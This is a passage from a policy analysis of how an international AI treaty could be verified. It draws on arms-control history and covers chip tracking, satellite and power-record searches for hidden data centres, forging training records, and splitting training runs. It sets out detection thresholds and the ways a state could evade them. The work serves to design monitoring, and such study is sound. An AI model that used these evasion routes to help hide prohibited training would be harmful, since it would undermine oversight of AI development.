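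The chemical industry is harder to monitor, because the same compound may go into a pesticide, a plastic or a nerve agent. The convention sorts chemicals into three lists by the danger they pose and their ordinary uses. Plants that handle more than a set amount must declare it and, above a higher amount, accept routine inspections. Roughly 5,000 plants have been open to inspection, and before the COVID-19 pandemic the OPCW visited about 240 a year. At that rate it would inspect the average plant about once every twenty years, although it visits the riskier ones more often.

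The Chemical Weapons Convention provides challenge inspections for suspicions that routine visits cannot settle. Any member can demand a search of any site in another member's territory at short notice. The accused government has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the search only by a three-quarters vote. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A government considering one may fear a demand in return, the exposure of its intelligence sources, or a search that finds nothing and so clears the suspect. The threat of a search may still have deterred some violations, but it becomes less credible the longer members go without requesting one.

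Two nerve agent attacks exposed omissions, or possible omissions, in what states had declared. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but in 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and UN and OPCW investigators held the Syrian government responsible. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its whole declared stockpile. Six months later someone used a Soviet-developed nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Inspectors who count tonnes of chemicals at industrial plants would not find the few grams needed for an assassination.

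The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. Inspectors would also have little to count, because a violator does not need to keep a stockpile. A laboratory can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a small culture, in the same kind of equipment that vaccine makers use.

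The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them at nominally civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. They learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. A workforce of that size had kept the secret for some fifteen years, which is a reason to doubt that whistleblowers would expose a violation of an AI treaty. Soviet scientists had far fewer ways to contact outsiders than most AI researchers do, but a state that planned to train AI systems in secret could impose similar restrictions.

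### The trade-off between transparency and security

Inspectors would miss less if they could go anywhere at any time, but states rarely allow this. Coe and Vaynman explain that an inspector who checks a base for banned weapons also learns how well it is defended and what else is there, which the inspecting state could use in a war.

In their model, one state might arm in secret and another wants to monitor it. Let τ be the probability that monitoring detects the arming. It has to be at least τ<sub>min</sub>, the level at which cheating no longer pays. More access raises τ but also reveals more secrets. Above some level, τ<sub>max</sub>, the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned, by attacking or building up its own forces, than keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if

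τ<sub>min</sub> ≤ τ<sub>max</sub>.

If deterring cheating takes a 70 per cent chance of detection, but inspections that give more than a 50 per cent chance endanger the inspected state, no level of access satisfies both governments. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating is higher for weapons that a state can build quickly or that would change the balance of power, and it is harder to reach when civilian items resemble the weapons. The chance that the inspected state can safely accept is lower where the inspected sites hold other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium with a ban on making them into weapons. The first requires visits to a few large plants, while the second could require searches of many military bases for a small activity that resembles ordinary explosives testing.

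In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing except arming, however large the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the other state would notice a violation at once and could respond as it would have without a treaty, so it would lose nothing by trying one. The inspection model in the previous section is more pessimistic because its baseline is compliance and it includes what a cheat keeps after being caught. Coe and Vaynman's baseline is a world in which the rival would be arming anyway, which is the better comparison for an AI race. However, their result depends on the assumption that enough access can make any violation visible, which is more plausible for battleships than for computer files.

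The history of naval limits fits the model. Battleships took years to build, mostly in open yards, so the powers that signed the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s could rely on spies and newspapers to detect violations. The signatories might miss a modest excess in tonnage, such as that of the Japanese cruiser *Atago*, but the British Admiralty expected them to notice a large one. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections because civilian factories could switch to military production. Britain refused inspections, partly because inspectors would have seen that its stocks of war material had, in the Admiralty's words, "dwindled to a dangerously low level".

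The same trade-off had much worse consequences in Iraq. After 1991 the inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes. That office also protected Saddam, at a time when the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such sites. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman believe that without the trade-off Iraq would have given inspectors full access and the 2003 war would not have happened. This is hard to test, since the American government had other reasons to want Saddam gone.

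The INF negotiations show that better inspection design can help. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive plants. Its later proposal covered far fewer sites and included the scanner at the factory gate. The Soviet leadership concluded that its generals were mainly trying to hide waste and incompetence. Both governments knew the final arrangement would miss some violations but accepted it because it would catch enough of them.

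A neutral inspectorate could also ease the problem by reporting only whether a state was complying. But both sides would have to trust it with their secrets, and some governments would not after the CIA's use of inspection teams in Iraq.

### When inspectors lose access

New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. By then neither side had counted warheads on the other's missiles for almost six years. Satellite images can still show silos and submarines, but not how many warheads a missile carries. Mely Caballero-Anthony of RSIS, a Singapore research school, wrote in June 2026 that the two largest nuclear powers had no formal limits on their strategic weapons for the first time in over fifty years.

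In Iran, the IAEA lost track of material it had already counted. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) puts the stock on the day of the first attack at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities. The agency's target for verifying such material is one month, but five months after the first attack it had not verified any of it and had lost continuity of knowledge at the damaged sites.

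Iran let inspectors into some undamaged facilities in the autumn of 2025, but access shrank again after a second war began in February 2026. In September, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council. By mid-November 2026, inspectors had recently visited only the Bushehr power plant, and the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran had also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the first attack. Nobody has ever inspected the plant, and its exact location remains unconfirmed, according to a Reuters report cited in Weiss (2026), *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*.

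Iran's deputy foreign minister said inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported in November 2026. The government may have something to hide, but it also has a security reason to keep outsiders away from sites its enemies have bombed twice. Military action meant to stop a violation can therefore end the monitoring that would show whether the action worked.

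### Conditions to test on AI

Arms control monitoring has worked best under a few conditions, each of which suggests a test for AI chips and models:

- Inspectors had a unit to count that corresponded to the danger, such as 8 kg of plutonium or one banned missile. For AI, a given number of chips running for a given time would have to mark a similar line, and better algorithms must not move it faster than the treaty's members can revise it.
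- Violations took longer than the gap between checks. A battleship took years, but a large training run may take weeks, so inspectors would need almost continuous information.
- The controlled item passed through a few places that inspectors could watch, like the factory gate at Votkinsk. Advanced chips may meet this condition. A copied model does not.
- Inspectors could separate permitted from banned activity without learning much else. In a data centre, they would have to recognise illegal training without seeing a company's weights or its customers' data.
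- Somebody was also looking for what the state had not declared. A perfect count in registered data centres would be no better than the correct accounts at Tuwaitha if a second set of chips were running elsewhere.
- The inspected state continued to grant access during a dispute. If it expelled the inspectors, the last count of its chips would remain useful only for as long as it took to move them.

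## Finding the AI chips that must be monitored

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the monitoring of AI chips into three tasks: bringing every new chip into the system, finding existing chips outside it, and preventing misuse of the chips inside it. Checks on how declared chips are used, covered in the next section, are worth little if a state also has hidden compute, meaning AI chips that nobody has declared to the monitoring body. Yet Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that they focused mostly on chips already inside the system.

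### Following new chips from the factory

An AI chip passes through several companies before anyone can use it. A fabrication plant, or fab, prints the circuits on silicon wafers. A packaging plant mounts each working chip beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the chip working. Other firms build the packaged chips into servers and install them in a data centre. In the system that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors register each chip at the fab and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored site. By default, members refuse to transfer chips anywhere else. If inspectors cannot track a fab's output, members halt production there.

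Chips are separate, numbered items, so accounting for them is more like counting nuclear fuel assemblies than measuring plutonium powder. The number leaving the fab should equal the number arriving at data centres, plus those in transit and those scrapped. Scrap is a weak point because every fab discards some defective chips, and inspectors would have to confirm that the discarded chips do not work. Each chip model needs a fixed amount of memory, so inspectors could check their count by using memory makers' deliveries to estimate how many chips the packaging plants could have finished.

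Inspectors would have far fewer plants to watch than chemical weapons inspectors do, because the AI chip supply chain is so concentrated. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. TSMC is the main fabricator, and no rival comes close to its scale in the advanced packaging that frontier AI chips use. If tracking failed altogether, members could still stop production of new chips by closing a handful of factories.

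Koopmanschap and Barten consider it infeasible at present for a state to build a secret fab for frontier chips, because such a plant is too large and complex to hide. Building a secret fab would become easier if older, simpler chips were enough for a violation, but building a hidden data centre would then be easier still.

Even with a narrow supply chain, monitoring AI chips would still require China's cooperation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the world's stock of AI chips, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Huawei recently overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least according to the chips' specifications. Inspectors in Taiwan and South Korea would not see what Chinese factories make for Huawei. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would each check that the other was tracking its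 own chips.

### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes ways to keep such a registry accurate. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to show whether any are removed. This needs no new technology, but governments would have to let in foreign inspectors.

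The alternative is for chips to report their own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a private key, a secret number that identifies it. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives four milliseconds after the message was sent, the signal has travelled at most 800 km there and back, so the chip is within 400 km of the server. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. Servers in several countries could together narrow the location to a region.

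This kind of location check reveals less than a visit, which may make it easier for a government to accept. However, anyone who extracted the private key could answer the check from another location, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to prevent this. New chips could have better protection, but older ones would need an additional processor, which inspectors can fit only to chips they have already found.

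Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for data centres. They argue that a covert data centre may be hard to detect and that several small ones can work together as one. A search is still necessary for chips made before tracking began.

### Accounting for chips already sold

At the start of an agreement, each member would declare its chips, and inspectors would compare the declarations with the manufacturers' sales records. Epoch AI has done something similar with public information, tracing 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. These figures must count H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, since Epoch AI counts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents as about a quarter of the world total. The two counts differ because some chips have more than twice the computing power of an H100 and others have less.

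Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to Chinese customers without naming the companies. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

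According to estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a million H100-equivalents is about as much computing power as Meta's frontier AI laboratory was using at the end of 2025, and enough to run dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once.

The limit is also less certain than it looks. Most confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* excludes smuggled chips from its total for China. Even a 5 per cent error in a stock of 20 million chips would be a million chips. Treaty inspectors could count chips more accurately if manufacturers showed them their sales records, because Epoch AI had to infer many sales from company accounts and analysts' estimates.

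Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI survey that had located facilities with about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the share at 46 per cent in December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79 per cent. The survey concentrates on large sites. Most of these are in the United States, and their owners often announce them. The share located is therefore a poor guide to the chance of finding a site that somebody wanted to hide.

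Registering new chips before an agreement takes effect would leave inspectors far fewer to search for. The world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. At that rate, about 70 per cent of capacity is less than a year old and about 91 per cent less than two years old. If the main producers registered new chips for two years before the agreement took effect, inspectors would have to search for only the remaining 9 per cent. Any hidden chips would also be at least two years old, and their owner could not replace them as they failed.

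### Satellites and power records

Data centres can be recognised from above mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100-equivalents fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres but produce about 10 megawatts of heat. Removing that heat takes cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are rare on buildings of that size. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with no distinctive equipment outside.

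Epoch AI's analysts also look for rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They usually start with a lead, such as a news report that Amazon was building in a particular county in Mississippi, and then search satellite images of the area. They can estimate a site's power from the number and size of its cooling fans. At a Google data centre in Omaha, this method gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling for one building, which almost exactly matched a permit document. But they also found that Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips, have no obvious fans outside, so even a large site may lack the feature that analysts most rely on.

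The usual figure for what satellites can detect comes from a single test. Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that sorts satellite images into data centres and other buildings. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The test included no data centres between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Four is also a small sample, and a classifier that found half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6 per cent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

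Searching a whole country for data centres is also harder than recognising one in an image. If a country had 100,000 buildings of a plausible size and the classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, inspectors would have 1,000 false leads to investigate.

Electricity records could shorten that list, because most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data centre's consumption hardly changes. But aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate, probably too low, of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. Inspectors could visit that many, since the IAEA covers a similar number of nuclear facilities in a year. The same estimate puts the number of data centres above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of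 ordinary businesses also use about 0.1 megawatts.

Power records are also of little use if the government controls the utility and will not share them, or if the site generates its own electricity.

### Informants and intelligence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for hidden data centres as a separate goal of verification, with satellite images only as a supplement. For early use, it proposes relying on programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. None of these requires new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

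The more people know about a secret site, the more likely one of them is to report it. Suppose that each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is 87 per cent (1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>) if 200 people know, but only 18 per cent if 20 do. The 87 per cent figure may be too high, because fear and loyalty can make everyone less willing to talk at the same time. The Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, stayed secret despite its huge workforce.

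Combining methods has a similar limit. A government that hides a site from satellites will probably also try to hide its power use and choose its staff carefully, so a site that escapes one method is more likely to escape the others. If satellites had a 50 per cent chance of finding a site, power records 40 per cent and informants 30 per cent, and each worked independently, together they would find it 79 per cent of the time, more than the 67 per cent required in the inspection model's first example. If sites that escaped one method were more likely to escape the others, the combined chance would be lower than 79 per cent.

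### When a government hides a site

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively conceals its chips, inspectors cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider a site at the upper end difficult to hide. This conclusion reflects a lack of evidence. They note that researchers have barely studied active concealment, and nobody has publicly tested how well a large site could be hidden from a determined search.

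*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether AI chips could be hidden on the seabed. A training run with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 150 to 200 megawatts. An undersea cable could deliver that power, and the sea would remove the heat. The main obstacle is maintenance. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Technicians fix many such faults by hand, which would be hard to do in a sealed capsule on the seabed.

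Building an underwater site would also attract attention. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require the same kind of pressure hull, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables. Teague and colleagues consider an underwater site less likely than one that is underground or disguised as ordinary industry, but they do not rule it out. An underground site would avoid most of the maintenance problem, but it would still need technicians, who would know about it and could become informants. Nearby sensors might detect vibrations from its cooling equipment, but inspectors would first have to know where to put them.

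### Better algorithms and a falling threshold

The discussion so far concerns a fixed amount of computation, but a compute threshold must fall as algorithms improve to keep representing the same capability.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study which estimated that the computation needed for a given performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. The central figure usually quoted is about three. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives the same study's total as a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year. The paper's own estimate for roughly the same period is 3,360-fold, or about 2.3-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points to much faster progress. Among newer models that matched the capability of earlier frontier models with less computation, it found improvements of 2 to 400 times a year, with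 a median of about 10. However, it had few data, and it describes the method as quite unreliable.

The table shows how far a threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have to fall over three years at different rates. The last column shows how many H100-equivalents could complete a run at the lowered threshold in 23 days, at the speed assumed in the first section. At the original threshold, the number is 1,000.

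| Yearly improvement | Threshold after three years | H100-equivalents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 125 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 37 |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | 5 |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | 1 |

Even the original 1,000 chips would draw only about one megawatt, well below what Clymer's classifier could detect. At the historical rate of three, the threshold would fall in three years to what a few servers in an ordinary room could reach. Satellites and electricity meters would not help at that scale, so inspectors would depend almost entirely on chip records and informants. At a rate of six or more, the ban would also have to cover runs that Scher and colleagues now leave unmonitored.

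An agreement may slow the algorithmic progress that undermines its limits on computation. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues restricts research on better algorithms, and limits on computation could also slow that research because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Nobody has measured how much the limits would slow progress.

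Past progress was also uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 per cent of the gains it measured (on a logarithmic scale) to one change, the move from an older network design to the Transformer, the basis of today's language models. A threshold might therefore hold for several years and then become outdated within months. The gains were much smaller for very small training runs, about 20-fold over ten years at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, but this matters little here because every threshold in the table is at least 100,000 times higher.

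Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would set a higher limit, banning training only above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. A run of that size would take 100,000 H100-equivalents about 230 days, so a violator would have to hide a very large site for a long time. If the limit were cut threefold each year to keep pace with algorithmic progress, it would be 3.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after three years, and a run of that size would still take 37,000 chips 23 days. A limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP is much easier to enforce, but it permits training runs a thousand times larger than the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow.

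### Training spread over many sites

A violator could also divide a training run among several smaller sites. Each would process part of the data and send the resulting changes to the model to the other sites over the internet. Developers normally prefer one large site, because the chips exchange so much data that slow connections leave them idle. Scher and Thiergart point out that a state trying to hide a violation of a ban may accept this inefficiency. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

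The draft by Scher and colleagues requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be registered. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections or work together on a task. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the draft was written, acknowledges a gap in this definition in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). The draft already prohibits spreading a training run over many unregistered clusters, but if inspectors found one of them, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

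MIRI simulated such networks and then added a second limit, on memory. Under this limit, clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, must also register. According to MIRI, this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many clusters. The violator would need tens of thousands of clusters and would have to send technicians to each one. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such a network could remain secret.

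This is plausible for a frontier-scale model, although the simulation extrapolates from published experiments to sizes that nobody has tried. It is less reassuring for a run just above the draft's limit. A thousand H100s would fill only about 63 clusters of 16. Even if slow connections tripled that number, far fewer people would know about the project than in MIRI's example. The best chance of discovering it might be to notice early that the chips were missing, but 1,000 chips are only one in 20,000 of a stock of 20 million.

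## Checking what declared chips and models are used for

Once inspectors know where a company's chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are doing. A data centre training a prohibited model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Several later proposals for telling them apart build on a scheme from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023).

### Snapshots, records and re-runs

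A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds part of the weights, which change constantly during training. In the first step of the scheme, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the work at random moments and copies these weights to storage. It also computes a hash of them, a short code that would almost certainly differ if even one weight were different, and keeps the hash where the owner cannot alter it. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each snapshot.

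A snapshot proves only that a chip held certain numbers at a certain time. To show where they came from, the developer keeps a record of every training run, containing the settings, the training data in order of use, and the full weights at regular checkpoints. It gives the inspectors hashes of this record so that they can detect any later changes. For each snapshot, the developer must produce a record that leads to the weights in that snapshot. If the record is genuine, it shows how much computation the run used and what data went into it.

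Inspectors test the record by repeating parts of the training. Repeating all of it would take as much computation as the original run, so they choose a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. They start from the earlier checkpoint in each pair, train on the recorded data, and check whether the result is close to the later one. They can't expect an exact match because small hardware differences make repeated runs diverge.

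Finally, inspectors examine a random sample of the chips. They check the serial numbers, compare the stored hashes with the developer's reports, and look for signs of tampering. The inspections are meant to catch a developer that reports honestly on most of its chips but omits the rest. An owner that does not want foreign inspectors on its premises can send the selected servers to a neutral site.

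Forgery is the main unsolved problem. Researchers have already fooled an early version of the re-run test with false records. A government could try harder, since it would have the true record to work from and might spend more on the forgery than on the training. Shavit suggests making developers commit to their data and settings before a run starts, when nobody knows what the snapshots will contain. That is difficult in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the data does not exist yet. Inspectors do have an advantage, because they can keep some of their tests secret. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed detecting forged code and data among the problems researchers had to solve.

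### How many samples inspectors need

Suppose a developer's record has 1,000 segments and re-running a false segment always exposes it. The table shows how many randomly chosen segments inspectors would have to re-run.

| False segments | Re-runs for a two-thirds chance of finding one | Re-runs for a 90 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 22 |
| 10 | 104 | 205 |
| 1 | 667 | 900 |

Inspectors can expose a record that is one-tenth false with about 2 per cent of the original computation, but they have to repeat nearly the whole run if only one segment is false. A clever forger would therefore put the whole lie in one segment, for example by claiming that this segment turned a half-trained model into a finished one. Inspectors should first check segments where the weights changed unusually much, then choose the rest at random.

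Inspectors can calculate how many chips to examine in a similar way. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them to continue an illegal run for 30 days after passing the limit. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of the 1,000 will hold at least one from that period. A randomly chosen chip then has a 0.95 per cent chance of holding incriminating evidence, so inspectors need to examine about 240 chips for a 90 per cent chance of finding some. Snapshots from before the run passed the limit are not evidence of a violation, because the developer might have stopped in time. Shavit's scheme therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit, unless inspectors set their own trigger lower.

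He estimated that 232 inspectors could find any run of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in the world within 30 days of its end, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. The limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose would require about ten times his estimate, and the number would rise further as the world's stock of chips grows.

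Timing is a bigger problem than staff numbers. At the chip speed assumed in earlier sections, a data centre with 100,000 chips could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in under six hours. Sampling might prove the violation a few weeks later, but the state would already have the model. Stopping such a run requires live monitoring or limits on what the chips can do.

### Evidence from chips, sensors and people

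Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of evidence, which they call layers. Each could in principle verify a whole agreement, so inspectors would have a backup if one failed. Their study is a working paper that had not gone through peer review, and the last column reflects their assessment as of mid-2025.

| Source of evidence | What it can reveal | What the inspected state must allow | Readiness |
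|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The code, data and model that a chip ran | Approved firmware, checks for tampering, perhaps new chips | Early versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Taps on the network | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | Devices on the links between chips or servers, and readable traffic | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
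| Power meters and other sensors, with re-runs | Chips that work harder or longer than declared | Sensors in the data centre, and code and data for re-runs | Unsolved problems with precision and forgery |
| Whistleblowers | Anything that staff know and choose to report | Legal protection and regular contact with inspectors | Available soon, with uncertain results |
| Interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Access to staff, on agreed subjects | Available soon, with uncertain results |
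| National intelligence | Anything that spies or intercepted messages disclose | No cooperation | In use, but hard for third countries to check |

The most detailed evidence comes from inside the chip. One useful feature, secure boot, lets a chip start only with approved system software. Another, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on data they keep secret from each other. The UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing to test a model's safety in a pilot project with OpenMined and the American AI developer Anthropic.

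But under a treaty, these features would have to work against a government that physically possesses the chips. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. Manufacturers often cannot repair such flaws in finished chips, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate sensors avoid some of this difficulty. Technicians can add them to existing chips, and both governments can examine a simple, open design for hidden functions. However, these sensors are imprecise. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, an illegal run on 1,000 of them accounts for about 1 per cent of the computing. Inspectors will miss it if their estimates of how much power the declared work should use are off by 2 per cent. Baker and colleagues designed their system to detect violations that use thousands of chips for several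 months, whereas a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP needs only 1,000 chips for 23 days.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic, arguing that a lower threshold does not in itself weaken monitoring inside declared data centres, because inspectors monitor each chip individually. That would be true if every chip had a reliable log or its own sensor, which would mean making and installing millions of devices, but not if inspectors relied on one power meter for each rack or building.

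Scher and Thiergart favour a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared work and control which other chips the chip communicates with. Its enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They expected most other technical methods to need years of research, but thought that physical access could often substitute for missing technology.

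Many proposals rely on that access. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors and only three include re-runs. The one by Harack and colleagues combines inspectors, cameras, devices on and beside the chips, and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained. Inspectors can count chips, trace cables and read meters, but they cannot see what the chips are computing.

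As with hidden sites, staff may report a violation, and large AI projects involve many people who could do so. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. Insiders could also expose an attempt to defeat the technical checks, since changing a chip's design usually requires approval from many people at the manufacturer. Whistleblowing is likely to become a weaker safeguard as AI systems take over engineering work and secret projects need fewer people.

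More kinds of evidence help only if they cover the easiest way to cheat. If inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of exposing a false record but only a 40 per cent chance of noticing undeclared work, a violator will leave the work undeclared, and the system's real detection rate will be 40 per cent.

### Telling training from inference

Nuclear inspectors can tell reactor fuel from weapons material by measuring it, but the same AI chips can do both permitted and prohibited work, sometimes within the same hour. Power use can suggest which kind of work the chips are doing, but Scher and Thiergart consider it unreliable against a government that is trying to disguise a training run.

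They think limiting the connections between chips is more promising. Chips that train a model together exchange updates to its weights, and one full update for a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, is 200 gigabytes. Sending it over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes about 27 minutes, and a training run needs many thousands of updates. The same connection could carry 10,000 words of text a second using less than a thousandth of its capacity. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones between the groups. They could check the cables without access to anyone's code.

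This stops large runs better than small ones. A single group of 128 H100s, at the speed assumed earlier, would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about six months without any outside connection. Methods that compress the updates or send them less often would also let separate groups train a model together, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want to ban research on distributed training.

Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction further. The model first produces many attempts at a task, which is inference, and a program then adjusts the weights to favour the successful ones. A company could present the first stage as ordinary use by customers and do the much shorter second stage elsewhere.

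Models can also gain ability after their main training. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which 100 H100s could reach in 23 days, for further training of existing models. But developers can improve a model's results without changing its weights, by giving it better instructions or more time to reason. The training limits do not cover this, although the draft's research ban is meant to cover better inference algorithms. A model might therefore become dangerous after inspectors approve it, so they would have to test it repeatedly. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of such tests is at an early stage.

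### When the dangerous model already exists

A ban on training works only while nobody has the model it is meant to prevent. Once somebody does, inspectors have to control its use, which is much harder because users can divide inference into small jobs on unconnected machines, and running a trained model takes far less equipment than training it. A model with 600 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 600 gigabytes and would fit into the memory of 16 H100s, the largest cluster that could go unregistered under the draft by Scher and colleagues.

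Copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged, whereas taking 8 kg of plutonium from a store leaves the store 8 kg short. If a developer publishes the weights, no government can recall them. Shavit notes that people could then run the model on consumer hardware, where enforcing rules would mean policing individuals' use of their own computers, which he considers unacceptable.

Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping weights that are still secret inside a few guarded data centres and monitoring all use there. A slow outside connection would help, since a thief would need at least 18 days to send out a 200-gigabyte file at 1 megabit per second. But the guards would have to protect the weights from the owner as well as outside thieves, because the government hosting the data centre may itself want a secret copy.

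Inspectors would also have to judge what people were using the model for. AI companies already look for users who seek help with biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues do not know how thorough this monitoring is. They are particularly concerned about models that can do AI research. In August 2025 they thought that existing models were not obviously good enough at such research for it to matter much, which made monitoring easier. Negotiators would have to reconsider that judgement for each new generation of models. Once models were good enough, a treaty that limited only training would leave its members free to use existing models to design better ones.

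### Verifying a ban on research

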